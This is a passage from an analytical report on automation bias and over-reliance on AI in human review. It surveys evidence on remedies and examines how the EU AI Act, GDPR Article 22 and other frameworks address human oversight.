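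Adaptive assistance is promising but hard to turn into a rule. The test with doctors had only 20 in each group, recruited online. The method also requires a measure of the user's trust, which participants reported after every problem. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the interaction instead, for example from how often the AI had recently been right, their best estimate correlated at only 0.51 with the reported ratings. In most jobs, people also would not learn the right answer after each case. A provider that knows when its users are becoming sceptical could use this to win them back, so the researchers want users to know that the system models their trust.

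### Workload, feedback and accountability

Reducing workload is a plausible remedy, but there is little direct evidence for it. Rosbach and colleagues and Shaw and Nave limited only the time for each case. Communications of the ACM describes a study by Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft in which people reported relying on AI more when short of time or knowledge, but self-reports may not match behaviour. The ten-second pause gives some support to a minimum time per case. None of these experiments tested a cap on cases per day, which would require more staff.

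Feedback has a better record. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, it more than halved how often an always-wrong chatbot persuaded people. But feedback teaches people how reliable a system is in general, not whether a particular output is wrong. If the system is accurate, the feedback is mostly positive and may raise trust further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour, so it may help to let new staff practise on cases where the system is known to fail.

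The closest test of accountability is still Shaw and Nave's experiment, in which a small payment and feedback together doubled the rate at which people overrode wrong answers. Buçinca and colleagues, Srinivasan and Thomason, and Yazan and colleagues also offered small rewards in their experiments, and over-reliance persisted in all of them. None of these experiments included anything like a disciplinary hearing. Accountability can also cause under-reliance if only people who follow the software are blamed.

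### Skill loss and unaided practice

All these remedies assume that the reviewer could do the task without the AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined whether doctors keep that ability when they use AI regularly. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

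At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen during colonoscopies. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), with a 95% confidence interval for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. With AI, the rate was 25.3%, so the AI looked useful compared with colonoscopies done without it in the same months, although the rate had been higher before it was introduced.

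The study was observational, and AI was not the only change. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for other patients. The centres performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first, so doctors may have been busier. The largest falls came at the centres with the highest initial rates, a pattern chance variation would also produce. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, cautions against concluding that AI alone caused the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, found no other direct evidence of skill loss from medical AI.

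A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss in detection. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share that found a growth of at least five millimetres. The rate went from 28.3% before to 27.2% after among experienced doctors, and from 31.9% to 36.3% among inexperienced ones. Neither change was significant. For both groups, the confidence intervals exclude a fall as large as the one in the Polish study, though the two studies measured detection differently.

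Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, the Polish result may come more from a habit of relying on AI than from a loss of ability. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suspect that doctors became less motivated and focused when they worked without it.

This complicates the case for regular unaided practice, which aviation regulators already address through rules on manual flying. The Polish doctors had plenty of practice, since the AI was off for 648 of their 1,382 examinations in the second period, and their detection rate still fell. The stronger case is for regular unaided testing, which would reveal a decline whatever its cause. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose measuring the change in unaided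 performance per unit of time,

(*Q*₂ − *Q*₁) / (*t*₂ − *t*₁),

where *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ are scores without AI at times *t*₁ and *t*₂. They tested their framework only in a simulation. In practice the difficulty is noise. By a standard calculation, reliably detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in one doctor would take about 820 unaided colonoscopies before and another 820 after. A rule would have to pool results across a hospital, or test doctors on recorded cases with known answers.

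### Ranking the remedies

The table ranks the countermeasures by the strength of the evidence that they reduce over-reliance. The ranking is a judgement, and the evidence for those in the middle is of similar strength.

| Remedy | Evidence | Ease of inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing, including one's own answer first | Good: controlled experiments on several tasks, but a cost when the AI is right | Easy: time stamps and first answers |
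| Easier checking and correction | Good where checking is truly easy | Medium: an inspector can count steps, but needs user tests to judge explanations |
| Assistance that adapts to trust | Promising: small experiments by one team | Hard: the system behaves differently for each user |
| Feedback and accountability | Some for feedback, little for accountability alone | Medium: feedback leaves records, but fear of blame does not |
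| Training | Limited: helped with errors of commission only | Easy to document, hard to judge |
| Displayed confidence | No direct comparison in these experiments | Medium: needs records of correct outcomes |
| Lower workload | Indirect and mixed | Easy: case counts and hours |
| General warnings | Weak | Very easy |
| Explanations that are hard to check | Can increase over-reliance | Easy to see, which may mislead an inspector |

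Having reviewers record their own answer before seeing the AI's does best on the two criteria together, but it adds a lot of work. A regulator could limit that work by requiring this step only for the most serious decisions, or for a random sample of cases that reviewers cannot predict, though sampling protects only the cases selected. The records also need checking, because a hurried reviewer can enter anything as a first answer. If first answers are barely better than chance, or are entered two seconds after the case opens, the hospital is keeping records without reducing over-reliance.

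## How does the EU AI Act treat automation bias?

The AI Act mentions automation bias in one provision, which requires providers to enable the people overseeing a high-risk system to stay aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first time EU law has explicitly mentioned a cognitive bias. The duty is mild because it does not expressly require anyone to show that reviewers catch more errors. It also covers only high-risk systems, which the European Commission has estimated make up 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market. Some of those will fall under an exemption that automation bias makes questionable.

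### What Article 14 requires of providers

Paragraph 1 of *Article 14 Human Oversight* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Paragraph 3 lets the provider build safeguards into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In the hospital example, the software company could hide the AI's reading until the radiologist has recorded her own, or instruct the hospital to have a second person read a sample of the scans marked as clear.

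Paragraph 4 requires that reviewers be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Point (b) adds that they must be able to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, especially with systems that supply information or recommendations for human decisions.

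Laux and Ruschemeier call this definition legally convenient but scientifically simplified. Because it refers to relying on an output, it fits errors of commission better than errors of omission. A radiologist who accepts a wrong "clear" reading is relying on an output, but a nurse who fails to check a patient because the monitoring software raised no alarm may not be, since the software produced nothing for her to accept. The separate duty to help reviewers detect malfunctions might cover her case, but it does not mention the psychological tendency behind her error.

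The provision's history gives little help in interpreting it. The provision was already in the Commission's first draft of April 2021. Laux and Ruschemeier quote a European Parliament opinion that referred to experiments and warned that people may trust AI more than their own judgement and miss chances to refine their skills. The final recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain an EU law's purpose, contain no such warning. A court deciding how much "remain aware" demands will find little guidance in the Act itself.

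Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will read their duty as requiring only a paragraph about automation bias in the user manual, which would be the cheapest way to comply. If they do, the provision will probably achieve little, because, of the remedies in the previous section, general warnings have the weakest evidence behind them.

### Two reviewers for biometric identification

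Article 14(5), which covers remote biometric identification, is the only part of Article 14 that prescribes a checking procedure. Remote biometric identification systems recognise people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces, gait or other bodily features with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

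A second reviewer helps less than one might expect if both are prone to automation bias. If each accepts a share *a* of false matches and they judge independently, a false match gets past both with probability *a*². At the acceptance rates from the hospital example, two reviewers who each accept 80% of false matches would together stop 36%, compared with 20% for one reviewer. Two who each accept 95% would together stop about 10%. The real benefit may be smaller, because both reviewers see the same match from the same system and may make the same mistake, and a second reviewer who always agrees with the first stops no additional false matches.

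The word "separately" suggests independent checks, but the Act does not specify whether the second reviewer may see the first one's conclusion. The rule also does not address errors of omission, because if the system fails to recognise a wanted person, neither reviewer receives a match to check.

The duty does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A police force could reasonably object that a suspect may leave the station while a second officer studies the image. But a false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception lets legislatures remove the Act's most concrete safeguard where a mistake may do the most harm to an individual.

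### What Article 26 requires of deployers

Article 26(2), as Laux and Ruschemeier quote it, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article does not mention automation bias, and it sets no minimum time per case or limit on workload.

How much the provision adds depends on how authorities and courts interpret general words such as "authority" and "support". A benefits clerk who needs her manager's permission for every override should not count as having "authority". "Support" is the word most likely to cover workload, because a hospital that gives a radiologist 29 seconds per scan is arguably not supporting her oversight. Courts have not tested either reading because the provision does not apply yet.

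Laux and Ruschemeier argue that authorities should read Article 26(2) together with Article 14. They reason that if the legislature considered automation bias important enough to name, the people a deployer assigns to oversight must be able to recognise it in themselves. Deployers would therefore have to enable this awareness wherever they control the causes of the bias. The researchers call this reading possible and plausible, and the wording hardly supports a stronger claim.

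### Awareness or less bias?

Reading the two articles together would also ease a mismatch that Laux and Ruschemeier find in the Act. Deployers control many causes of automation bias, such as workload, yet only providers have a duty that mentions the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier trace this to EU product safety law, which focuses on whoever supplies the product. Lawmakers discussed moving a significant part of oversight to deployers, but the final Article 14 does not do so.

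Another problem is that the Act requires awareness of automation bias rather than a reduction in it, and a measure can achieve one without the other. A radiologist who has to record her own reading before seeing the AI's may rely less on the AI without learning anything about automation bias. A lighter workload might have the same effect. A notice on her screen would tell her about the bias but may not change her behavior. Read literally, Article 14(4)(b) would count the notice towards a provider's compliance, but not a design that makes her record her own reading first.

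Laux and Ruschemeier avoid that result by relying on the word "effectively" in paragraph 1. Oversight is not effective if reviewers keep approving wrong outputs, so Laux and Ruschemeier read the article as requiring measures that make automation bias less likely. They reject the view that a provider has met its obligation once it has given reviewers the means to become aware of the bias, whether or not they become aware of it.

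The rejected view has some support in the text. Paragraph 4 refers only to enabling reviewers, and only as far as is appropriate and proportionate. A software company also cannot make a hospital's staff read its instructions. A court could accept that oversight must be effective and still hold that a provider complied by supplying reasonable tools, even if the hospital used them badly. Laux and Ruschemeier's reading serves the article's purpose better, but a provider that invests in reducing bias today cannot be sure that the law requires it. Their reading would also let an authority treat biased decisions as evidence of a breach, which raises the problem of proving bias, covered in a later section.

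The Act also leaves out algorithm aversion. A provider could therefore comply by making reviewers more suspicious, for example by expressing doubt about every output. Rejecting good advice would harm the deployer and the people whom the decisions affect. In the hospital example, once the hospital had the better system, a radiologist who wrongly overturned just 1% of correct readings added more errors than she removed. The duty to help reviewers interpret outputs correctly reduces this risk a little, because a reviewer who understands an output should also recognise when it is sound.

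Laux and Ruschemeier do see reasons for the legislator's caution. Research on automation bias in high-risk uses of AI is still developing, and researchers don't yet understand well how different biases interact. Legal scholars also disagree about how law can reduce cognitive biases. The Act also covers fields as different as exam scoring and border control, so a measure that helps in one may do harm in another.

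Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on human-AI interaction as a whole, not only on automation bias. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with the evidence on causes and remedies. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias would be best, but they expect lawmakers and standards bodies to be reluctant to accept the cost. A cheaper alternative is a checklist that psychologists have verified. They concede that industry may capture the writing of standards. A firm could also complete most of a checklist without changing how its reviewers behave.

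### The exemption for supporting systems

None of these duties applies if the provider can show that its system is not high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, such as deciding who receives welfare benefits. Article 6(3) exempts a system on that list if it does no more than

- perform a narrow procedural task,
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed,
- detect patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it, or
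- prepare for an assessment that a person will make.

A system that meets any one of these conditions is exempt, on the reasoning that it does not materially influence the decision. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, documents the assessment before selling the system and registers it in an EU database. No authority has to approve the exemption in advance. Systems that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate them automatically, never qualify.

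Automation bias undermines that reasoning because the conditions depend on what the provider intends the system to do, while its influence on a decision depends on how people use the output. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a reviewer may over-rely on a system that is only meant to support her. In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists made their own estimates but on average moved about halfway towards the AI's.

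The second and third conditions give some protection because they require a person to finish the task before the AI's output comes in, which resembles the cognitive forcing described in the previous section. But the doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study also gave their own diagnosis first, and they still accepted some wrong AI diagnoses that contradicted it.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that a provider claiming the exemption should first have to address the safeguards in Article 14(4)(b) in its self-assessment. They consider it an open empirical question whether this would reduce the risk enough. It would at least make the provider consider how people will use the system before deciding that oversight rules are unnecessary.

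### The Commission's draft guidelines

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, would close part of this gap. Under the draft, human involvement does not affect whether a system's purpose falls under Annex III. It matters only for the exemption, as evidence that the system's task really is procedural or preparatory, or that it merely improves finished work. A provider therefore could not make a system low-risk simply by requiring a person to take part. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a hiring tool may be high-risk even if a recruiter formally makes the decision, provided that the tool's output heavily influences which candidates advance.

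The European Commission also reads the four conditions narrowly. A preparatory system may supply general information, but it falls outside the exemption if it gives a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case, and in most cases if it scores or ranks the material for an official. Under the third condition, human review must be "meaningful and comprehensive". The reviewer has to consider both the system's result and the evidence from the first assessment, and the system should explain any discrepancy it flags. A provider cannot gain the exemption by splitting one system into modules that look harmless separately, because the Commission would assess them together if their joint output materially influences a decision.

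The table gives an example of each condition from the draft. The last column is an inference from the research on automation bias and does not come from the Commission.

| Condition | Use that could qualify | What would disqualify it | How over-reliance could still cause harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Filing visa documents into fixed folders | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" | An official never opens a document that the system misfiled |
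| Improving completed work | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different result | An official assumes that a decision without flags is correct |
| Detecting patterns | Comparing past eligibility checks for quality assurance | Proposing outcomes in live cases | An official changes a correct but unusual decision to fit the pattern |
| Preparatory task | Listing the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending whether to grant the claim | An official overlooks a provision that the list left out |

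Most of the harms in the last column are errors of omission. The Commission's approach works well against outputs that tell an official what to decide, which invite errors of commission, but less well where the system determines what the official sees. For example, if a system's list of legal provisions leaves out an exception that would entitle a claimant to benefits, an official who trusts the list will refuse the claim, even though the system recommended nothing. The Act assumes that such a system has very little influence, which is true only if officials keep looking for what is missing.

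The draft's passages on human involvement and the exemption do not mention automation bias. A provider that meets one of the conditions does not have to assess separately whether its system creates a risk of harm, although the Commission accepts that some risks may remain. The provider's written assessment has to describe the system's purpose, why the system would otherwise be high-risk, which condition applies, and why the system does not profile people. It does not have to include the check that Laux and Ruschemeier proposed. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that supervise products on the market, can afterwards demand the assessment, order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and impose penalties if it misclassified the system to avoid them.

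Even the final guidelines will not be binding because, as the European Commission notes, only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission took comments until 23 June and has no formal timetable for adopting a final version. On 28 July, Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a vendor's article, described the text, still a draft, as the reference for every classification decision made before the rules apply. A provider that follows the draft therefore runs some risk that the final version will differ.

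The Commission plans further guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of providers and deployers. These would be the natural place to explain whether "necessary support" includes enough time for each case.

### The draft standard on human oversight

A draft European standard that covers human oversight, prEN 18229-3, may provide part of what Laux and Ruschemeier asked for. DIN, the German standards institute, published the English version on 7 August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and the public could comment until 7 October. DIN sells the text from €105.20, and only the table of contents is free.

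Clause 5.5, "Automation bias and human factors", has one sub-clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. If the second requires providers to run a test, the standard will go beyond the wording of Article 14(4)(b) and come close to the option that Laux and Ruschemeier thought too expensive to be likely. The testing sub-clause's title doesn't specify who has to test, on which users, or what result would count as a failure. Judging by the page numbers, clause 5.5 takes up less than a page, so neither sub-clause can go into much detail.

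Other sub-clause headings in the draft also correspond to problems in this section. They cover overload, measures that the deployer carries out, and keeping reviewers of biometric matches independent. No heading refers to algorithm aversion, although "human factors" is broad enough to include it.

The standard will have legal force only if the Official Journal cites the final version. Even then, the presumption of compliance would help the provider show that its system meets the Act's requirements, but it would not by itself show that a hospital had given its radiologists enough time. Marcelin (2026), in *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, a note from the European Parliament's research service, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still developing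 the rest. For now, providers designing oversight tools have to work from the text of Article 14.

### When the duties apply

The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not change the wording of Articles 6(3), 14 and 26 but postponed when they apply. The duties for the uses listed in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The legislature cited late standards, late guidance and the delay in setting up national authorities, which would have made compliance more expensive.

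Systems already on the market when the duties start come under them only if their design later changes significantly, so many will be exempt for longer. If even one unit is on the market by then, the exemption covers the whole type and model. For example, if a company sells the first copy of its scan-reading software in July 2028, a private clinic could buy an identical copy in 2030 without Article 14 applying to the software or Article 26 to the clinic. Software that its maker updates often may lose the exemption sooner, depending on what counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event.

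The European Union also allowed the Commission to limit the application of particular requirements, including Article 14, for products whose own legislation protects people at least equally well. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. The effect on automation bias rules will depend largely on whether it accepts as equivalent a product law that requires human control but never mentions automation bias.

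In the meantime, the duty most relevant to reviewers is AI literacy under Article 4, which has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers every provider and deployer, whatever the system's risk level. The Omnibus softened it into the duty to take supporting measures described earlier, and organisations need not guarantee any specific level of literacy for any individual. According to the recitals, the original, stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. The Commission must now publish practical examples, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, must adopt recommendations with common objectives.

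Article 4 requires organisations to consider their employees' experience and the context in which they will use the system, so a hospital should train radiologists differently from billing staff. But Article 4 does not mention automation bias, and an employer could probably comply with a course on operating the software that never covers over-reliance. This gap matters most for people who review the output of systems exempt under Article 6(3). Their employers will owe them no duty under Article 26 even after 2028, so Article 4 will remain the Act's main provision on their training. Data protection law may still limit how far a decision can rely on the system's output, as the next section explains.

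## What do other general frameworks require, and why add rules by sector?

The AI Act places its duties on a system's provider and deployer. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, protects the person a decision affects, but only when the decision is fully automated. Over-reliance can therefore bring a decision under Article 22. If a bank clerk approves every automated refusal without reading it, the decisions may count as fully automated even if the bank calls them human.

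### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), called this a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody complains. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law with safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. In all cases the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

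Article 22 relies on human judgement in two places. Its prohibition does not cover decisions in which a person is really involved, and when an exception to the prohibition applies, the remedy is review by a person. Automation bias weakens both safeguards. An official who reviews a refused application usually knows the automated decision, and nothing in the article requires the official to form their own view first.

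The word "solely" leaves unclear how much a person has to do. A Dutch consultation paper, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), equates a solely automated decision with one that lacks meaningful human intervention. The Dutch data protection authority published its guidance that July. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, assessors must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use. This test is useful because a reviewer who looks only at the algorithm's inputs is unlikely to notice what it left out.

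The text of Article 22 may change. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objects that the European Commission wants to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, which is separate from the AI Act amendments the EU has already adopted. The compromise text described in the Council of the EU's April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), keeps the prohibition and its limited exemptions. It adds that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that national governments agreed their position on the whole package in October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet agreed its own. The current Article 22 applies until the institutions adopt a joint text. The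 change to "necessary" would probably let more companies decide without a reviewer, and applicants would then depend more on the review they can request afterwards.

### When a score is already the decision

The CJEU case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates a score that predicts whether a person will repay. It told OQ her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

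A court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision. The CJEU found that it could, because "decision" is a broad term, the score resulted from automated profiling, and, according to the Wiesbaden court, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Where a score plays such a determining role, producing it falls under Article 22. The CJEU feared that a narrower reading would let companies circumvent the article by treating the score as merely preparatory. OQ would then have had no right to an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not have given her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

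The ruling is based on what people do with the output rather than who formally has the last word. That makes it important for rules on over-reliance, but the CJEU's test measures how much the output influences decisions, and a strong influence can be justified. Suppose a bank refuses 196 of 200 applicants with low scores. If only four of the scores were misleading and the loan officers spotted all four, their reliance was appropriate. If 40 were misleading and the officers spotted four, they refused 36 people who would have repaid. The refusal rate is 98% in both cases. Article 22 can treat the two cases alike because it protects people from decisions effectively made by machines, whether or not the machines are accurate. Applying a rule against over-reliance, however, requires knowing which scores were wrong.

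The test also depends on evidence about practice. According to a 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, whether a score could be a decision was less clear than whether the other conditions applied, and the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave. An individual applicant can't easily show how a bank treats thousands of others. A credit agency that wanted to escape Article 22 could also encourage banks to depart from its scores occasionally, which would make the scores less decisive without improving anyone's judgement.

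### Twelve assumptions about human oversight

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, examines why human oversight fails. It lists twelve assumptions it considers flawed and illustrates each with a case.

| Flawed assumption | Illustration |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions it was built for | In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
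| The system will hand over unusual cases | A British symptom checker missed serious conditions such as heart attacks |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | Radiologists became less accurate when an AI's suggestions were wrong |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises | Police in Durham frequently followed a tool's rating of suspects' risk of reoffending |
| Reviewers have authority to decide | An advisory group could not change the algorithm that adjusted UK exam grades in 2020 |
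| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override a system that pushed the nose down |
| Reviewers have the means to override | Managers in some Polish job centres discouraged or banned changes to an algorithm's classifications |
| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when wrong advice came with simple explanations |
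| Oversight can make up for a poor system | IBM's cancer adviser suggested unsuitable chemotherapy, and many doctors lacked the time to challenge it |
| Reviewers know what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked the training to interpret a score for partner violence |
| Reviewers are able to do it | The safety driver of an Uber test car was watching television before a fatal crash in 2018 |
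| Reviewers have the right intentions | Australian welfare staff, under targets for volume, issued automated debt notices without proper review |

These cases are illustrations, so they don't measure how often each assumption fails. Some also don't involve automation bias. The Boeing pilots distrusted the system, and the Australian staff may have known that the notices needed checking. The EDPS describes a similar problem in a European Commission study of 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests before fairness. Making reviewers more alert would not solve that, so a regulator would have to look at the targets and incentives that employers set.

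Several of the assumptions are about the workplace, not the software. For example, nobody could learn from the Polish algorithm's documentation that local managers had forbidden staff to change its results.

The EDPS proposes that where reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should presume that the decision is automated and apply effective oversight. This resembles the CJEU's reasoning, although the EDPS says that it is not interpreting the law. It calls oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, a more demanding standard than the awareness mentioned in Article 14 of the AI Act. It also warns that laws based on simple assumptions about oversight can leave providers and deployers with unclear duties. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, similarly concludes that both laws contain too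 little about the quality of oversight and the place of human overseers in an organisation's governance.

### The UK, the United States and Singapore

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act also relaxed the prohibition, so organisations may make most significant decisions automatically if they inform the person and let her respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

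The British wording is clearer than "solely" because it makes plain that a signature at the end of the process is not enough. It still leaves open whether a reviewer is meaningfully involved if she studies every file and always agrees with the machine. She may be, if the machine is very good. To prove it, an organisation would need evidence that she disagrees when the machine is wrong.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published an AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Organisations that follow it should define who oversees a system, and assess and document how the oversight works. In 2024, NIST added a profile for generative AI that lists twelve risks. One of them, "human-AI configuration", covers automation bias, over-reliance and algorithm aversion, as well as people treating a system as human or becoming emotionally attached to it. The AI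 Act leaves out algorithm aversion. But the NIST framework is voluntary, so ignoring it does not in itself break the law. Organisations that use it also decide for themselves how much over-reliance is acceptable.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched a voluntary framework for AI agents in January 2026. Agents are systems that carry out tasks in several steps, such as comparing suppliers and then placing an order. The framework advises organisations to limit in advance what an agent can do and to decide which steps, such as making a payment, need a person's approval. It warns that people may over-trust an agent that has worked reliably, and it recommends checking regularly whether human oversight is still effective.

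It is hard to choose when an agent should ask for approval. If it asks at every step, the person will soon approve by habit. If it asks only before the payment, she sees a reasonable invoice and may never learn that the agent overlooked a cheaper supplier earlier. Asking only before the payment makes errors of omission more likely, and a record of her approvals would not reveal them.

### Grading by harm

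All these frameworks base their duties mainly on how a system is used and the harm it could do. Article 22 and the British test depend on whether a decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The AI Act lists uses and products. NIST's framework uses the likelihood and severity of harm, and Singapore's uses factors such as whether an agent's actions are reversible. Some name over-reliance as a risk, but none imposes a stricter class of duties on an organisation because its system design or working conditions make over-reliance likely.

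Suppose two hospitals buy the same scan-reading software. In one, the radiologist has four minutes per scan and records her own reading first. In the other, the radiologist has 29 seconds and sees the AI's reading as soon as the scan opens. A conscientious manager would notice this difference in a risk assessment, but the same duties apply to both hospitals.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) comes closer to regulating the conditions themselves. It asks EU institutions whether they cap reviewers' workload per shift, test how reviewers perform without the system, reassess oversight after each update and plant errors where this is safe. It also asks whether they audit a sample of logged decisions with both positive and negative outcomes, which could expose some errors of omission. The EDPS describes the list as a self-assessment, not a formal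 compliance test. The list sets no workload limit or pass mark, probably because no single figure would suit every institution.

### The case for sector rules

The main argument for sector rules is that figures such as minimum review times are hard to set for every sector at once. In an EDPS example, checking that a picture labelled "person driving" shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence. A minimum review time long enough for judging offences would waste hours on checking labels. The tendency to follow wrong advice and its apparent causes also vary between kinds of work, so a remedy that suits pathologists may not suit benefits clerks.

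Sector regulators also have better access. A medical or aviation authority can enter a workplace, look at rosters and attach conditions to a licence. Enforcement of Article 22 depends heavily on individual complaints, and complainants usually see only their own case. OQ complained in October 2018, the data protection authority rejected her complaint in June 2020, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023, but the case then had to go back to Wiesbaden. Cases that raise new legal questions are slower than most, but even from a quick complaint an authority learns about one refusal and little about how the bank's staff work. A banking supervisor could ask for the records of every refusal and check whether officers ever looked beyond the score.

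Finally, sector regulators often hold incident reports, which can show whether similar errors recur at one hospital or with one product. But people can report only the errors they notice, and automation bias produces errors that go unnoticed, so incident data need to be combined with checks on cases that seemed to go well.

### The case against them

The size of the effect may vary more within a sector than between sectors. In the medical experiments described earlier, pathologists were near the bottom of the range and inexperienced radiologists near the top. Part of that gap comes from how the researchers counted, but how easily people can check the AI's output probably matters too, and that depends on the task. A nurse matching a label to a prescription may have more in common with a clerk matching a receipt to an expense claim than with a radiologist. If so, regulators should write rules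 for types of task, because a single rule for medicine would be almost as crude as a general one.

A more practical objection is that sector rules could fragment oversight. A university hospital that uses AI to read scans, shortlist job applicants and grade students could face three regulators, each with a different idea of adequate review. In South Korea, several agencies enforce digital rules, and they have both clashed and cooperated. EU organisations already face overlapping duties because data protection law and the AI Act both provide for human intervention, though in different contexts. Adding sector rules could mean keeping three sets of records about the same reviewer, which would leave her less time to review.

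Gaps between sector regulators may do more harm than duplication. SCHUFA said that the banks made the decision, but the banks lacked the information to explain the score. If SCHUFA and the banks had each answered only to their own sector regulator, neither regulator might have considered the whole decision. The CJEU could close the gap because the GDPR applied to both. Sector regulators may also share the outlook of their industry. A banking supervisor worries first about whether loans are repaid, and might tolerate wrong refusals that cost the bank little. The professionals in the Commission's study put their employer's interests before fairness. A general regulator for data protection or equality has more reason than a sector regulator to care about the applicant.

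General-purpose assistants are the hardest case for sector rules. A doctor, a solicitor and a benefits officer can all use the same chatbot, perhaps on their own phones and without their employers' knowledge. Each sector regulator can restrict its own professionals, but none is well placed to tell the provider how the chatbot should express uncertainty, and their rules could contradict each other. Habits may also spread between settings. Yazan and colleagues found that people who used chatbots more also trusted them more, so a doctor's private use could affect how carefully she reads an AI summary at work. No experiment described so far has tested whether this happens.

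### General duties with sector detail

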